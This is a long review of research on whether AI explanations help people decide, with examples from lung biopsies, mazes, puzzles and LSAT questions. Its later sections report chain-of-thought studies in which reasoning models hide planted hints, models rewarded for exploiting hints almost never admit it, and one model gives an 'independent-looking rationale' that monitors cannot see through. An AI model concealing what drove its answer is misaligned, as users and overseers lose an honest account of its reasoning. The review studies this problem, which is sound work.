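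The study covered nine infants, and the team judged its success by whether clinicians trusted the system. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, so the study does not show whether the graph improved their judgements. The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed about only one infant, the eighth. The system put the risk at 76 per cent, while the clinicians had concluded that it was low. One clinician said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

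## When people can check what an explanation says

The Norwegian clinicians dismissed the clenched fist within minutes because the graph led them to a few seconds of video that they knew how to judge. A coloured patch over a nodule gives a doctor nothing similar to check. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that this difference explains why explanations help people in some experiments and fail in most others. On this account, an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct. Whether it also describes how the system reached its answer matters much less for a single decision.

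### A maze with the path drawn in

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers yes. If the system gives only that answer, she can either accept it or solve the maze herself, in which case the answer has saved her no work. If the system also draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes that the system got wrong. This way, she can do better than either she or the system would alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than she does. Researchers call this complementary performance.

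Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, which probably take exponential time to solve but whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here the drawn path is the proposed solution. Checking it can prove that the maze has an exit but not that it has none, since another path might work even if the drawn one crosses a wall. Fok and Weld expect that even a line covering only 90 per cent of the route would save enough effort to help.

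The advantage disappears if the maze has three exits and the person must say which is nearest. A path to the recommended exit shows that she can reach it, but not whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that showing only this path would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Their prediction is another reason to show people evidence about every option. A biopsy recommendation is also a comparison, so a doctor can't check it if she sees evidence about only one option.

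Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people check an AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that use highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm an answer about his birthplace. But when the AI judges a film review to be positive, highlighted praise for the special effects does not confirm that judgment, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

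Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People failed to achieve complementary performance in 21 of the 24, including a study of sepsis treatment. They achieved it in the other three, but also did so when shown only the system's recommendations and confidence scores. The explanations in the remaining five results did allow verification, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. The tasks in those five were mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

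The split is striking, but Fok and Weld chose the labels after the results were known, and an explanation that worked can look checkable in hindsight. Independent raters who had not seen the results would provide a better test. There were also only five successes.

The theory does give plausible reasons for the failures. A system can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, and then nothing in the explanation looks wrong. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to solve the problem from scratch. In other tasks, chance limits what anyone can verify. For example, nobody can confirm from a defendant's file whether he will commit another crime.

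The biopsy case falls in between. The doctor could not verify from the explanation whether the nodule was cancerous, but she could check whether it had grown. That fact was enough to change her decision, though the diagnosis remained uncertain.

### Help without verification

Guo and colleagues object that Fok and Weld tie usefulness too closely to verification. An explanation can provide information about the right answer, but it can also help a person use information she already has. In the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, heatmaps and similar reviews carried 40 to 50 per cent of what an ideal reasoner could have learned from the text. The rest was in the text itself, and an explanation could help people use it only by changing how they read. A figure for the system's overall accuracy contains even less information about a particular case. Guo and colleagues point out that it can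 still be more useful than a detailed explanation, if a person learns from it that the system is unreliable and relies on her own knowledge instead.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as help. Fok and Weld ask whether a person with an explanation does better than either the person or the system alone. Guo and colleagues ask whether the person does better with the explanation than without it. So the hotel-review experiment appears as a failure in Fok and Weld's table, even though Guo and colleagues calculate that its heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10. Random highlights, however, raised accuracy nearly as much.

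The objection is strongest in cases like that of a radiologist who looks again at one corner of a scan because it is highlighted, and notices something the system missed. She makes a better decision without having verified the system's recommendation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar idea through a form of feature attribution that accounts for how the information relates to the right answer as well as to the system's prediction. It reports better performance with this method than with an established one, but calls for tests in real workplaces.

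When a person can neither check an explanation nor learn anything else from it, Fok and Weld recommend following whichever of the two, the person or the system, is more likely to be right. They contrast this with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which following advice is appropriate only if the advice turns out to be correct. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and the system predicts that neither will default. One repays and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, the lender was right to follow the system in the first case and wrong to follow it in the second, although nothing distinguished the applicants beforehand. In another of their examples, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a system 99.999 per cent. If she is unsure, she should follow the system, and that remains the right choice even if the system turns out to be wrong.

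### What checking costs

People often accept wrong advice that they could have checked. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this overreliance is partly a choice, whereas earlier researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow a model from behavioural economics in which people weigh the effort of a strategy against its expected benefit, though not necessarily consciously. They predict that people will check an explanation when checking is much easier than doing the task alone, and when a right answer is worth more to them.

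Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a person needs two minutes to solve a large maze and ten seconds to trace a path that the system has drawn. The system is right 80 per cent of the time. If she traces every path and solves only the mazes where it crosses a wall, she spends an average of

10 + 0.2 × 120 = 34 seconds

on each maze, and saves more than a minute compared with working alone. Now suppose the system writes out its path as a list of directions, which takes 100 seconds to follow. Her average rises to 124 seconds, so she would do better to ignore the explanation. She could also simply accept every answer, which takes no time and makes her right in 80 per cent of cases.

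Whether checking is worth 34 seconds depends on the reward. If she always solves the mazes that fail the check, checking raises her accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent. That earns her an extra 0.2 cents per maze if each right answer pays one cent, and an extra ten cents if it pays 50 cents. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, the gain at the 50-cent reward would shrink to 2.5 cents. People therefore have less reason to check more accurate systems, although each remaining error does as much harm as before.

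Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their predictions in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people in a pilot study. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from the earlier studies for comparison.

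| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the path made a mistake | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
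| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, with or without the path | Both the larger bonus and the path reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people would give up to see an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes and for highlighted paths |

The written directions in Study 2 gave the same path as the highlights ("left, up, right" and so on), but participants had to transfer each step to the maze. The directions had no detectable effect on overreliance compared with a suggestion alone. This result supports the cost account and counts against the idea that giving people a reason always makes them more trusting.

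Study 5 measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between mazes with only a suggestion, for 100 credits, and mazes that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. After each choice, the program adjusted the lower offer to find the point where the participant had no preference. People would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. They would also give up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference of roughly two cents. These preferences matched what helped people, unlike in the study of fat in meals, where people preferred the explanation that was worse at helping them catch errors.

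Some of the results are weaker than the summary suggests. Study 1 does not show that explanations help more in large mazes than in small ones. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 in large mazes (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.16 in small mazes (−1.68 to 2.17). The interval for small mazes is so wide that the effect there could have been just as large. People may have accepted too few wrong suggestions in small mazes for the researchers to measure a reduction.

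The zero error rate in Study 3 comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong suggestions. With only 45 chances for an error, a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced none. The blue line also required a program that could detect exactly where the path had crossed a wall, and a system that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct them instead. The result shows that people reject advice when they can see it is wrong, but few real explanations make errors so visible.

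Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the effort of checking to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. They suggest that judging whether a review is positive was too easy for people to need help, and that guessing and adding up the calories in each listed ingredient took about as much work as guessing the calories in a meal from its photograph. Both suggestions are reasonable, but researchers could explain almost any disappointing result by saying that checking took too much effort. They can avoid this by measuring the effort in advance, for example with the pricing method in Study 5.

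The maze is also an unusually favourable task. Its answer is certain, it requires no expertise, and it comes with what Vasconcelos and colleagues call "perfect" explanations. They point out that highlights on a photograph or a sentence usually show only part of what drove a prediction. They don't know whether the results would hold in medicine, where the stakes are higher and the answer may be uncertain.

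### How much people look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, planned to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. The task was again to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Three-quarters of them also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, as highlights in a table, a bar chart or a longer text. To find out who was paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in some explanations, and 87 per cent of the participants tested this way missed it.

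The researchers later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well. It also appeared with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. But the recorded times support the same conclusion. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output. Other things being equal, they spent about 46 per cent less time on it when the AI agreed with their first answer than when it disagreed.

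Skimming an explanation after agreeing with the AI saves effort, as the cost account would predict, but it makes people less likely to notice when they and the AI have made the same mistake. Participants barely looked for such mistakes, and they abandoned an answer that the AI had endorsed in only 0.68 per cent of cases. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave out these shared errors.

Participants did not make better decisions when they took longer. Their final answers were right 75.1 per cent of the time when they took less than two seconds, and 66.8 per cent when they took more than 20. Hard cases probably took longer and produced more mistakes, so these figures don't show that careful reading is useless. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it, so people evidently gained something from the suggestions, even when they only glanced at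 them.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared kinds of explanation in an experiment with 274 people. Some saw which features had influenced the AI's advice, some saw examples of similar cases, and some saw both. None of these explanations measurably improved any form of reliance compared with the advice alone. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, although these explanations seemed to make the system's predictions easier to understand.

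Casolin and colleagues note that other comparisons of these styles conflict. In an image task, examples helped people identify wrong advice. In a clinical setting, examples and feature attributions made no significant difference to how often people accepted recommendations. When people classified photographs of birds, examples that contradicted the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. A person can use an example to check a suggestion only if she can tell whether the example resembles the case she is judging in the way that matters. Otherwise she may treat a good match as a sign that the system is competent.

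### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) provides the most direct evidence on how the task matters. The participants in all three of its studies were university science and engineering students, who earned ten Israeli shekels for each right answer.

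In the first study, 27 students solved a type of puzzle used in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a neural network trained on such puzzles. The students had learned that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time.

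The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations therefore made the students more confident but not more accurate. They also did not help the students catch the AI's mistakes, since the students were right in 33.67 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation.

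With 27 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But there is reason to expect little benefit, because checking the explanations takes effort. A student who wants to check a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to match each phrase to the shapes, much as participants in the maze study had to match written directions to the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar. The heatmap showed which patches of the image had affected the network's output, but it didn't give a rule that anyone could test.

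The second study compared forms of support across five groups of 20 students, with each student solving ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right about six and wrong about four. Students without AI help were right 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 to 60.5 per cent in the four groups with help. Accuracy did not differ significantly among those four groups.

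Their error recovery seemed to vary more. Students who read the language model's explanations replaced 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers with the right one, compared with 37.5 per cent for students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. But the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). A study this small could miss an important difference, so the result doesn't show that the formats are equally good. It also gives little evidence that showing probabilities works better. The explanations and the probabilities came from different AI systems, and the researchers picked puzzles separately for each group, so some groups may have seen AI errors that were easier to spot.

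Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well a simple rule would have chosen between the AI's answer and the student's. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's most probable option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's. It would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students who saw the probabilities and 60 per cent for the AI alone. The researchers set the threshold before they looked at the students' performance, but they tested the rule on answers from only 20 people. If the result holds up, a designer can sometimes use a system's uncertainty better by dividing decisions between the system and people than by asking people to interpret numbers.

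The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with an AI that was again right about six of them. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, the probabilities and one set of explanations. The expert explanations drew on a commercial guide to the test.

| What participants saw | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
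|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With language-model explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the prediction alone. Students who read them followed more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, as people should with a decision-supporting explanation. They were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

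Verifiability could explain this result, because a student can compare a short written argument with a written question line by line. The instructions may also have mattered, since ChatGPT-5 was told to write a sentence or two about each of the four answers, whereas Claude had explained only its preferred choice in the visual puzzles. If the students saw all four explanations, they were like the person who sees the paths to every exit. But Cohen and colleagues did not test either possibility. The two tasks also differed in the AI systems, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were, since ChatGPT-5 was often highly confident in wrong answers. The expert explanations were also short and in words, but they helped much less.

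The finding on error recovery needs particular caution. It is based on 20 students in each group, who answered four questions that the AI got wrong. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, so one set is probably a copying error. If the statistics are for accuracy, there is no published test of the difference in error recovery.

The researchers also chose questions to make the AI wrong 40 per cent of the time. Suppose it had been right 90 per cent of the time and students had responded to right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would then have been right in

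0.9 × 0.892 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.85

of cases, which is worse than the AI alone. At these rates, students beat the system only while its accuracy is below about 81 per cent. They might respond differently to a better system, but an explanation that helps people correct a weak system will not necessarily help them improve on a strong one.

### Making people think first

An explanation that people can check is of little use if they don't check it. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

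Forcing people to wait might make them check more, because accepting an answer at once no longer saves them time. But a wait doesn't give them a way to check. It should therefore help most when people could spot an error but don't bother, and do little when the explanation is a red patch over a nodule. If the wait only makes people more reluctant to agree, it will lower their accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time.

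Later results are mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite a large 2019 study in which answering before seeing the AI's output improved people's performance, and a 2022 study in which it made them less likely to agree with an AI. In the same team's 2026 experiment, answering first led people to accept more wrong predictions. Their 2025 data suggest one reason the method can fail. Everyone in that analysis had answered first, yet they spent less than five seconds on the AI's output nearly half the time. People who have already chosen an answer may look at the advice only to see whether it matches theirs.

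The staged puzzle study also required students to answer before seeing the advice and paid them for correct answers, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show what effect answering first had. It shows only that answering first and a cash incentive are not enough to make an explanation useful.

Fok and Weld suggest combining the two approaches. Forcing designs take time and effort and often annoy people, and an explanation that is quick to verify would reduce that burden. In the biopsy case, the hospital could give the doctor a reason to check the explanation by asking for her own view before showing the score. It could then give her something definite to check by putting last year's measurement on the screen beside the scan it came from.

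### The average across experiments

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a statistical summary of many experiments (a meta-analysis) on decisions people made with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations. Guo and colleagues report that the explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions.

That is a reason to doubt that any explanation is better than none, but the average combines tasks that may have little in common. A language model's explanations left accuracy roughly unchanged on Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles and raised it by 24 points on their logic questions, so the mean of the two results would describe neither task. Fok and Weld's theory also predicts an average close to zero if most of the explanations that researchers have tested are hard to check. Such an average can't confirm the theory, however, because explanations that people ignore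 for some other reason would produce the same result. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could measure how long people take to check each explanation, and how often they succeed, before testing whether it improves their decisions.

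## Whether an explanation describes how the system works

Tracing the path in Fok and Weld's maze shows a person that the maze has an exit, but not how the system reached its answer. The path would be just as useful if the system had guessed that an exit existed and drawn the line afterwards. In medicine, it is easy to confuse claims about the patient with claims about the software. "This nodule has grown" is a claim about the patient. "The score is 30 per cent because this nodule has grown" is also a claim about the software, and it can be false even if the nodule has grown. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that computer scientists use "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

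### One nodule, two claims

Suppose that this time the doctor opens last year's scan and finds that the nodule has grown from 5 to 8 millimetres. Growth is a reason to suspect cancer, however the system computed its score. The system may have used the nodule's texture, and a separate program may have added the sentence about growth. The sentence would still have led her to a real sign of cancer, which she could check against the scan and judge by her own training.

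But she also has the score, and to use both she needs to know whether the score already takes the growth into account. Suppose again that growth is six times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules. If the system counted the growth, the probability of cancer stays at 30 per cent. If the system ignored it and used only features unrelated to growth, she should multiply the odds of 3 to 7 by six, which gives odds of 18 to 7, or a probability of 72 per cent. A patient who wants a biopsy only if the probability is above 50 per cent should have one if the system ignored the growth, but not if it counted it.

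The same question arises when the growth turns out to be an error, as it did in the original example. If the system had never used the old measurement, correcting it would have left the score at 30 per cent instead of lowering it to 6 per cent. The doctor would then have had to weigh the absence of growth against that score herself, and the risk might still have been above the hospital's 10 per cent threshold.

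An unfaithful explanation can do more harm when a doctor uses it to decide how far to trust the system with later patients. Suppose the hospital sends patients with worrying symptoms to its newer scanner, and the system has learned to give higher scores to that scanner's sharper images. If the doctor believes the scores depend on growth, she will expect them to be sound for anyone with an earlier scan. If the hospital then starts using the new scanner for everyone, the scores will become much less useful, and she will have no reason to suspect it. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, her trust was never warranted, because a false account of the system caused it.

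### Changing the input and running the system again

The most direct way to test a claim about a system is to experiment on the system. To test whether growth explains the score, an engineer can change last year's measurement from 5 to 8 millimetres, run the system again and see whether the score falls to 6 per cent. If it stays at 30, the explanation is wrong. The engineer should also change something the explanation does not mention, because a system whose score changes sharply after any small change would pass the first test even if growth were unimportant.

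In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to AI agents that consult several sources before giving advice. Their display ranks the sources by an influence score. In one demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst, and the display ranked his social media profile first, with a score of 0.74. When the researchers excluded the profile and ran the agent again, it recommended becoming a data scientist. They also report that removing the top-ranked source changed answers more than removing a low-ranked one.

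The scores alone are weaker evidence. They mostly measure how closely the text of a source resembles the text of the answer and of the agent's reasoning, and Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores do not measure cause. A source can resemble an answer because it agrees with it. In a second demonstration, about buying shares, the four sources scored from 0.66 for the news to 0.70 for the company's accounts. The researchers inferred that the agent had given more weight to the accounts, but a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence for that. Running the agent without the news would have been a better test. Of the 50 people who tried the display, 92 per cent rated the ranked evidence as helpful, but the survey did not measure whether it improved their decisions.

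Removing one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose a system gives a score of 30 per cent if a nodule has grown, has a ragged edge or both, and 6 per cent otherwise. If a patient's nodule has both features, removing either one leaves the score at 30 per cent, so neither appears to matter. SHAP, one of the feature attribution methods in Guo and colleagues' medical demonstration, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Growth adds 24 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so SHAP credits it with 12 points and the edge with the other 12. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction even when all of them work correctly, and a doctor who sees only one set of scores will not know that another method would have given different ones.

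Saliency maps have failed more basic checks. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys what the classifiers have learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Rudin gives an example in which a classifier's maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Rudin objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then can't see that the wrong labels would have produced the same picture. The maker of the biopsy system could address this by showing the map for "harmless" beside the map for "cancer". If both were red over the nodule, the doctor would know that the map didn't explain the choice between them.

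### Planting a hint

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers usually add a factor instead of removing one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

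*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known experiments, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in 2025. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. In another experiment, rewarding models for exploiting hints during training led them to do so more often, but they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

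Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. One of the six types of hint put the target answer first in the list of options, and it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five added text to the question and changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's size had little to do with its rate.

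DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the changes in answer may have happened by chance, and in those cases leaving the hint out of the chain of thought would be accurate. But Young used settings meant to make the outputs repeatable, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the omissions.

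A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), examined how much the method of judging matters. A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of the 10,276 cases. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the chain of thought depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it, which gave the figure of 69.7 per cent.

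| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is X | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose X in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's data tags list X as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects X | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got X from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

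The gap is widest for the professor hint. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought did not rest on the professor's opinion. This difference would matter to a doctor. If a colleague's referral letter calls a nodule suspicious, a model might mention the letter in its chain of thought but give only the scan as its reason for diagnosing cancer. The doctor would know that the model had read the letter, but not that the letter had changed its answer. The choice of judge also affects which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless the researchers also state how they judged it.

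Most users read the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young searched both for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to pick one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a user who read only the reply would usually not have learned about the hint.

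### Hints from emails and files

AI agents also pick up information while they work, for instance from emails or files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the information makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and let each model learn the user's leanings, for example liberal or conservative. This information came in the user's message or as the result of a software tool that the model appeared to have used. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

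Among answers that matched the user's leanings, the researchers counted how many had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this share was lower when the information came through a tool rather than a message, and when the model had to infer the user's views. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. The wording was identical in both cases, so it cannot explain the gap. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

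A model's answer may match a user's views without being caused by them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position when it lacked the information, but they did not rule out other causes in each case. The comparison between message and tool is more reliable than the absolute rates, because other causes should affect both about equally. If the finding carries over to medicine, a system that finds the referral letter while searching a patient's records will be less likely to disclose the letter's influence than one that receives it in the doctor's question.

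### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model (*Safety overview*, 2026). Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from what it wrote. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, since a chain of thought can leave things out and still contain enough to expose a problem.

In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced an answer. Astra scored lower than the earlier model at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the second model needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote longer chains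 of thought.

In one test on health questions, Astra's chain of thought did not reveal what had shifted its answers. The influence was a change planted in the prompt, apparently a patient's opinion, but the chain of thought presented what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". A doctor could still check whether that rationale was medically sound, but she would not learn from it that the patient's opinion had swayed the advice. Compared with the earlier model, Astra mentioned the influence more often in its final answers but revealed less about it in its chain of thought.

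OpenAI adds that its broader concerns are based largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than the earlier model to break safety restrictions. The results on hints and health questions did not depend on that instruction. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

Some outside experts worry more about what other companies will do. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes their reaction to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more of the work without writing any text. They feared that competitors would take the technique further, until no one could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had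 made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. That is a forecast, but it points to a real weakness in relying on written reasoning, which developers can observe only while models still need to write it.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that people should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models they can read directly, such as a short list of rules. She describes an explanation of a black box as usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but if the imitation matches the original in only 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which ones.

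An imitation can match nearly every output of a system and still rely on different factors from the system itself. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated the scores partly by using race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a system that does not. Outsiders might have settled the question by changing one factor at a time and rerunning COMPAS, but the method is secret.

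Rudin argues that simple models are often almost as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, contrary to the usual objection that they are less accurate. According to her, a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each of these entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

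However, her claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad, because it applies only to explanations that imitate a whole model. "Without the growth, the score would have been 6 per cent" is a claim about one patient's score, and an engineer can confirm it without copying the system. Her evidence on accuracy comes mainly from data in tables. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, where it is harder to say what an interpretable model would be, though she expects that designers can make these models more interpretable without losing accuracy. The system that reads lung scans is a computer vision system, so the same difficulty applies to it.

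*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that simple models are inadequate for many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Suppose a black box is right for 90 patients in a hundred and a readable model for 85. The readable model makes up the difference only if doctors using it correct at least five more errors per hundred patients than doctors using the black box, after subtracting the right answers each group wrongly overrules.

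Others doubt that simple models explain themselves. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that such models need explanations too. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, but some of them may not affect the answer. It might check whether a patient is over 60 before checking whether the nodule has grown, yet give the same answer for growing nodules at any age. The path for a 61-year-old with a growing nodule would then include his age, although it made no difference. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) raises the related problem that people read more into a faithful explanation than it specifies. The study used decision trees and another transparent type of model to guarantee that the explanations matched the software.

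### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York. Most had help from a model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some of these people saw the formula, while others saw only its result. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the flats.

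People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary flats, they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

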